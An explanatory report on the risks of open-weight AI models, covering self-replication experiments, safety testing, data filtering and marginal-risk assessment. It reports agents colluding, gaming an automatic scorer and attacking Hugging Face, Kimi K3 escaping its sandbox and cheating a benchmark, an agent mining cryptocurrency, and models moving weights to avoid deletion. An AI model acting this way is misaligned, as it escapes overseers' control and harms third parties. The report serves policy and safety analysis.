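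Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied an open-weight Qwen model.

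| Model | Access | Refused | Successes in the remaining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
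| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Leaving out the refusals is reasonable for open-weight models, since a user can remove that behavior. The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that they are equally capable, because with so few attempts either true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 50%, and GPT-5.4 had the harder task of copying a larger model.

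In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and didn't intervene again.

The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Each also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. A copy that tries *m* suitable machines and succeeds on a fraction *p* of them makes *p* × *m* new copies. At a success rate of 33%, each copy has to find more than three suitable machines. At 6%, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on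 the third machine of a chain, it has to find about 17.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built in June 2026 partly avoids this obstacle. Only some of the machines it takes over have to run the model, and the rest send requests to those machines. The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, after planting common flaws in each one. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. After seven days without human help, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Because the worm didn't rely on a model provider, no provider could stop it by banning an account.

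This is the strongest evidence that small published models can sustain an attack, though only with help. The researchers wrote an elaborate scaffold to supply the technical knowledge that a small model lacks. They have withheld it, so someone with considerable skill would have to build another, which people with much less skill could then use.

All these agents copied themselves because someone told them to. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-copying in its tests. Some experiments have produced related behaviour under pressure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites research in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes how ROME, an open-source agent trained for jobs such as coding and travel planning, obtained resources for itself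 by mining cryptocurrency without permission.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack the company later investigated with GLM-5.2, were also doing something nobody had asked for. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant them to work in isolation. By the test makers' estimate, 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method.

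METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. About 700 joined the attack. METR infers from their written reasoning that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

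About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. For the test, OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and they can't rule out that the model misled them.

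Several parts of this also apply to published models. Copies of an open-weight model can divide up work and share their discoveries if they find a way to communicate, and an honest company could accidentally give them an impossible task. A downloaded model also runs without the provider's filters, so in that respect OpenAI's unusual test conditions are normal for an open-weight model.

Other parts don't carry over so easily to open-weight models. Few users could afford to run tens of thousands of agents, and no test has shown an open-weight model to be as persistent as OpenAI's research model. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies that document deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but there was no evidence that any of the agents had independently escaped their operators' control.

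In the nearest case, a mild one, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached the internet while the firm Frontier Security was testing it, downloaded the test answers and used them. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the testers had left the connection open by mistake, and the model attacked nobody. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* reports that Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI, whose software the test used, blamed the testers' configuration. Both explanations can be true. An agent that takes any shortcut it finds is safe only as long as its operator never leaves one open, and a published model will have many operators.

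Downloaded weights would have made the biggest difference after the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The company also had the agents' records and could show them to outside investigators. If the agents had run on downloaded weights, their operator could have switched off those copies, but the model would have remained available to everyone else. The operator could also have chosen whether to keep or delete any records.

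A provider's oversight can fail. OpenAI could in principle observe everything, yet its agents attacked another company for days. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were surprised that the laboratories lacked the internal controls to notice such behaviour as it happened.

### Whether cost and unreliability limit the danger

The need for expensive hardware has become a weak objection to the risk from long-running agents, though sceptics can also reply that these agents still get stuck. The smaller Qwen models that copied themselves run on a single chip, which Air and colleagues say costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A worm that runs on stolen machines costs its owner nothing for each new victim. Even the strongest models can get smaller from one version to the next. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity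 Gains*, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2. So two H200 chips could hold it at 4 bits per parameter, while GLM-5.2 needed four chips. Cost still limits scale, because an attacker who wants hundreds of strong agents at once has to find the chips to run them.

Agents still often stall before finishing a task, but a developer shouldn't rely on this to keep a model safe after publication, since users can later attach a better scaffold to the same weights. GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios every time. Palisade's agents often broke in but didn't finish the copying, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded less often on each successive machine, though the machines also had different flaws. Both sets of tests also showed improvement. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios, and the success rates of the two closed model families that Palisade tested rose from 6% to 81% and from zero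 to 33% within a year.

Getting stuck is also a much bigger obstacle for a rogue agent than for a criminal using an agent. A rogue agent has to find computing power, stay hidden and recover from every failure without help, whereas a criminal can pay for the chips, choose an easy target and take over when the agent gets stuck.

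## Testing and hardening a model whose safeguards can be removed

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. This works fairly well for a closed model, because people will use the same version that was tested. With an open-weight model, a determined user can replace that version with one that doesn't refuse.

### What a refusal hides

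OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss included questions requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge of the subject. A version that OpenAI had retrained scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

A model can refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Further training can undo that suppression. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the hidden capability by comparing safeguarded models with versions modified to remove the safeguards, using biochemical and hacking tasks. They tested two families of open-weight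 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference grew with size. Testing only the safeguarded model is therefore most misleading for the largest models, which are also the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats standard test results as only a lower bound on what a modified model could do, and considers a worst-case test necessary before publication.

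### How a worst-case fine-tuning test works

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer retrains its model before release to see what a malicious user could make it do. The developer first chooses which harms to test for and what level of ability would be unacceptable. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create a known biological threat. The developer also has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate, since a hobbyist and a well-funded criminal group could do very different things with the same weights.

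The developer retrains the model to comply with every request, then trains it to excel at the dangerous task, using the best data and methods the imagined attacker could get. Many tests stop after the first step. That may be enough if further training wouldn't make the model any better at the task, but the developer can't know this without trying it.

The developer next adds a scaffold and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and then measures the result. Zhang describes three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and human uplift trials. In an uplift trial, one group of people works with the model and a similar group works without it, for instance with only a search engine. These trials come closest to measuring what matters most, how much the model helps a person, but they are slow and need many participants.

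Before deciding whether to publish, the developer compares the retrained model with existing open-weight models and the best closed models. A model can be below the unacceptable level of danger and still be more dangerous than anything available, so the developer needs both an absolute standard and a comparison.

Loss of control requires a different kind of test, because the concern is what an agent does unprompted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent open-weight model, describes audits that give the model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. The model's developers rated the risk as limited, partly because people could still measure its behaviour before release and check afterwards what it had done. When others download the weights and run the model themselves, checking what it has done depends on whether each operator keeps records.

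### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the best-documented worst-case test with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, further with OpenAI's own methods. They tested biology and hacking but left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

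One round of training brought refusals close to 0% without lowering the model's general ability. The team then trained a separate version to excel in each field. For this they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, because earlier work had shown that browsing raised scores considerably. The training data combined public and in-house question sets with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They added the protocols because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

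| Test | What the model has to do | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions about practical know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
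| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |

For TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, so that a model could not look up the answers. Retrained gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

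OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the comparison understates what the other open-weight models could do if an attacker retrained them, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which is the safer error when the purpose is to justify a release.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out a long attack. They rated four ranges easy and one medium.

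The extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Its scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of it beat o3 on any hacking test. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless the researchers gave it hints. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it only 4% of the time. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

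The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be feasible when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not when attacking a live system.

OpenAI had asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability, and OpenAI published the weights.

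Petropoulos and colleagues, who object that each developer decides alone, add that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that keeps changing. SecureBio's tests and METR's comments provided some outside scrutiny, but neither organisation had a say in the release. Still, OpenAI tried to find out what gpt-oss could do when it didn't refuse, whereas earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused.

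### How far models have moved since

The hacking result was reassuring mainly because gpt-oss was a poor agent. Wallace and colleagues traced most of its failures to general weaknesses. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers were trying to fix these weaknesses to sell better coding agents.

In August 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish an easy cyber range without hints. In October 2026 Irregular, using different tests, reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of its 13 simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss may have been right for August 2025, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

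The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 also suggests that more training can matter much more than it did for gpt-oss. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to take full control of how a program runs. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 6%. SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai, writes that the two GLM models share the same base model. (GLM-5.3 would then be as large as GLM-5.2, and the 320 billion parameters reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* would be wrong.) If the base model is the same, the new ability came from what Z.ai did after the initial training. Few users of GLM-5.2 could match Z.ai's data and budget, but a good worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have given some warning of what GLM-5.3 could do in August.

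### What evaluators found in GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards after its release, using only prompts. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. For each model CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

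GLM-5.2 responded very differently when CAISI gave it work to do instead of asking it questions. It never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, even though each task could run to 300 turns. The tasks contained no stated criminal purpose, and security professionals do the same work legitimately. A safeguard that reacts to malicious wording will therefore miss much of the work an attacker would give an agent.

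GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not correctness, so the scores are weak evidence of how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2's capabilities in these fields only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because safeguards matter as much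 as ability. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

The two evaluations are compatible, since SaferAI gave the model tasks, while the refusals CAISI saw were responses to openly malicious questions. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face in July for the same reason: it didn't refuse to work on attack code. Training the model to refuse all such work would have blocked Hugging Face's defenders, at least until they removed the refusals, and wouldn't have stopped a competent attacker for long.

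Better refusals would probably not have lasted anyway. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The Next Web notes that FAR.AI also found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of those models can patch the jailbreaks.

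The CAISI and SaferAI results can't replace a worst-case test. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, even when testing ability. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, because the model never refused the tasks that involved building an attack. But CAISI didn't retrain it to be better at hacking, and judging by GLM-5.3, it probably could have improved.

Resistance to hijacking is one safeguard that survives publication, because it protects the person running the agent, who has no reason to remove it. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack an agent at work. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the American closed models.

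### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If safety training suppresses a capability without removing it, a more durable approach is to prevent the model from acquiring it. Developers can do this by filtering the training data, removing documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text.

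Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword search looked for terms associated with dangerous biology and approved every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then judged the rest. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

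To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on these questions without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while blind guessing scores 25%. So the team built a stricter version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on it, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

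The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas defences added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and some within a few dozen. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models.

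However, running 10,000 steps costs only about $100, since each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. But only one person has to pay this, because others can then download the retrained model, just as they now download versions without refusals.

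Filtering has a more serious gap when the model is an agent. The filtered models answered well when researchers gave them a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That is less reassuring if an agent can find, read and apply a hundred papers that its user wouldn't understand.

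The team also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology. This didn't reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Whether the protection lasts

Claims that a defence resists retraining have often failed when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models, notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues were also testing their own method, although they attacked it harder than most earlier teams attacked theirs.

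Later work supports filtering over the alternatives, with qualifications. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, which can discard a lot of good text along with a few dangerous lines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead. *DETER* (2026), a study of another way to suppress knowledge during training, summarises their findings that token filtering removes the unwanted skill with less damage to the model's other abilities and tolerates some labelling errors, but works less well if the developer starts partway through training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford also found that filtering reduced the unwanted skill more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 has about 400 times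 as many, so relying on this trend at that size means extrapolating a long way.

Filtering also depends on labelling, because a developer can remove only what it recognises as dangerous in an enormous body of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in specific parameters, which the developer then deletes. Knowledge from dangerous documents that nobody labelled tends to collect there too. *DETER* reports that this method also resists retraining and can outperform filtering when the labels are poor.

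The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later trained the published model on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. According to the protein study, nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the lost ability came back.

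OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also shows that a mild filter may do very little. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. The remaining half probably still contained most of the facts. *Deep Ignorance* removed almost all the training documents its keywords caught, but its models were too small to be of much use to anyone. Neither study tested a strict filter on a strong model.

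### Separating dangerous skill from general ability

A filter on training data is worth having only if a model can lose the dangerous skill and stay useful. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines, proposes that some dangerous abilities depend on specialised knowledge that a developer can withhold, whereas many people assume that such abilities simply grow with general intelligence. The paper treats this as an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed.

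Biology is the best case for the hypothesis. Much of what a weapon-maker would need to know is experimental results, such as which conditions worked and which didn't. Nobody can derive these by reasoning alone, and they appear in a limited number of identifiable papers. A model can write good software or explain a contract without having read any of them. *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with this, since its filtered models lost the target knowledge and kept the rest. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and small models, and a search tool can restore some of the missing knowledge.

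Hacking looks much harder to separate from general programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, and keep testing ideas until one succeeds. A programmer fixing a bug does the same. The gpt-oss study also suggests this, since the model failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at working through long tasks, not because it lacked knowledge of attacks. A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but removing the underlying skill would make the model a worse programmer and less useful to people who want to find and fix flaws in their own software.

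The separation can be partial. Turning a flaw into a reliable attack takes specialised techniques, and a developer can choose not to train a model in them. GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2 suggests that this choice matters. Leaving out that training would give defenders some time, but someone with enough money could add it after release.

Filtering is also unlikely to make an agent better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues found that it works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. An agent's willingness to break its user's rules to finish a task seems much more like a general tendency than precise knowledge.

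### How worst-case tests go wrong

A worst-case test can easily miss the worst case, most directly when the retraining is weak. *DETER* cites evidence that better-chosen training settings can make a defence appear to fail much sooner, so it tunes the settings of its attack instead of relying on one standard choice. The goal of the retraining can also be too limited. Thinking Machines retrained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before publishing them, but describes no attempt to make them better at carrying those requests out.

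Too small a budget has a similar effect. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, which is a lot for a criminal but modest for a government. Testers can also run out of suitable training data before they run out of money. Wallace and colleagues had many cryptography puzzles to train on but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which a serious attacker would most want the model to find.

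Poor agent software can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI used basic scaffolds, but its researchers cite work in which more elaborate scaffolds that track progress and divide a task among several agents did better. Small details also matter, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI had good instructions and checked its setup against Z.ai's published results. An evaluator who lacked such instructions and didn't check the setup could easily underestimate a model.

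A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Thinking Machines had the evaluation firm Apollo Research test Inkling for this, as well as for scheming and sabotage. Retraining offers some protection when the test measures ability, because the training rewards success and a model that holds back will score badly. It helps much less with tests of behaviour, because a model that has learned to act well whenever a situation looks artificial could pass every audit and still break rules in real use.

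Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the Irregular tests that Pogorelec describes, for example, memorised code inflated GLM-5.3's results. A model with a browser may also look up the solutions. Researchers can often catch such errors by reading the records of successful runs. Missed ability is harder to catch, because a model can fail in the same way whether it can't do the task or nobody has trained or equipped it well enough. A developer whose model scores just below the danger threshold should therefore assume that somebody with its weights may be able to raise it above that threshold.

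## Comparing the model with what is already available

Even if a worst-case fine-tuning test shows that a model could become dangerous, publishing it may not make the world more dangerous, because attackers may already have something just as good. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models.

### Where the idea comes from

Such comparisons are older than modern AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open-weight models. Some researchers had warned that these models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and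 Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was already on the internet.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing the risk of a misuse: identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties. It checks seven earlier studies against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

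Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But they found a considerable added risk for sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, since it concerned the much weaker models of early 2024.

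### A simple product

For one kind of attack, a developer can write marginal risk as

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where *N* is the number of people who would try, *p₁* is their chance of success with the new model, *p₀* is their chance with the best alternative, and *H* is the average harm of a success. Suppose 1,000 people would try, the model raises their chance from 4% to 5%, and each success does $1 million of damage. Publication then adds ten successes and $10 million of harm.

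The formula leaves out that a free and convenient model may tempt more people to try, which raises *N*, and that a capable agent may let each attacker do more damage, which raises *H*. The result should also be an amount, not a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Comparing a model with what is already available works much better for misuse than for loss of control. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), loss-of-control scenarios have no real baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. Loss-of-control risks can also add up across models. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second model like it could double the total risk. Evidence that a model behaves no worse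 than its rivals is therefore much less reassuring than evidence that it offers criminals nothing new.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which alternative it is compared with. In this invented example, 1,000 people would try, each would have a 5% chance of success with the new model, and each success would cost $1 million.

| Baseline | Chance of success with it | Extra successes | Extra harm | What the comparison measures |
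|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1% | 40 | $40 million | The effect of AI in general |
| Closed model with safeguards | 2% | 30 | $30 million | The effect of having no provider in control |
| Best existing open-weight model | 4% | 10 | $10 million | The effect of this release |

The last row is the relevant one for a decision about a single release, because attackers will use whichever alternative serves them best. A closed model would be the best alternative instead if it were strong enough and its safeguards weak enough. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe without checking how well their safeguards work.

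How much a model adds compared with a search engine can change quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search. A typical 2026 model therefore adds almost nothing compared with other models of that year, even though it adds a lot compared with a search engine.

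Developers often don't make clear which comparison they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. According to Williams and colleagues, by October 2025 the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to comparisons with competitors' models, some only implicitly.

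A new model can add risk even if an equally capable one is already available. It adds none only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival has done so, but the conditions also apply to publishing weights. For example, a famous model may reach people who had never heard of an obscure one with the same abilities.

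### The assessment of Inkling

When Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in 2026, it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add "material" risk to what other open-weight models already posed, because neither model was among the most capable of the time. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since people can customise it and it handles more than text.

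Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three parts of the internal tests. The first part covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second used a wide range of harmful requests, some of which required the model to act as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

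Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release.

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and awareness of being tested |

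They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where they compared safeguards, Inkling's were not meaningfully weaker. The company also ran its own weapons and hacking tests on versions of Inkling it had retrained to comply with harmful requests, and these performed comparably to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk, since people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in these fields.

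This is a good argument about criminals who could just as easily download another model, but a weaker one about the harms that Handshake AI examined. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, become more common as more people use risky models. A model that is no worse than its rivals still adds harm if it reaches people who would otherwise have used a safer one or none at all.

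Outsiders also can't check how close the comparison was, because Thinking Machines didn't name its baseline models, give scores or define "material". The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Small steps that add up

Inkling passed because other developers had already published models at least as strong. The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that a model slightly more dangerous than the existing ones might also pass, because the increase is small, and would then become part of the baseline for the next release.

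Suppose five developers publish models one after another, each 10% riskier than the last. Each developer accepts an increase of only 10%, but together the five releases raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). If each step took two months, as the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 did, all five would take less than a year.

Judging each new model against those already available can let risk rise gradually, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to a frog in slowly heating water. Williams and colleagues describe a faster version, in which one careless developer lowers the standard for everyone who uses its model as a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if developers also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

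One remedy is a fixed threshold, a level of danger at which a developer won't publish a model, regardless of what others have done. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this approach and calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. In the example, a threshold of 130 would stop the third release. OpenAI used both a threshold and a comparison for gpt-oss.

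But total risk is harder to estimate than a difference in risk, partly because catastrophes are rare. A threshold also binds only the developers that adopt it. If a rival has already published a model at 146, withholding one at 135 protects few people.

Another remedy is to count the cumulative risk by keeping an old baseline alongside the new one. A developer would then report both the latest 10% increase and the total increase since, say, 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting the total would reveal the 61% increase, but it wouldn't settle which developer should stop.

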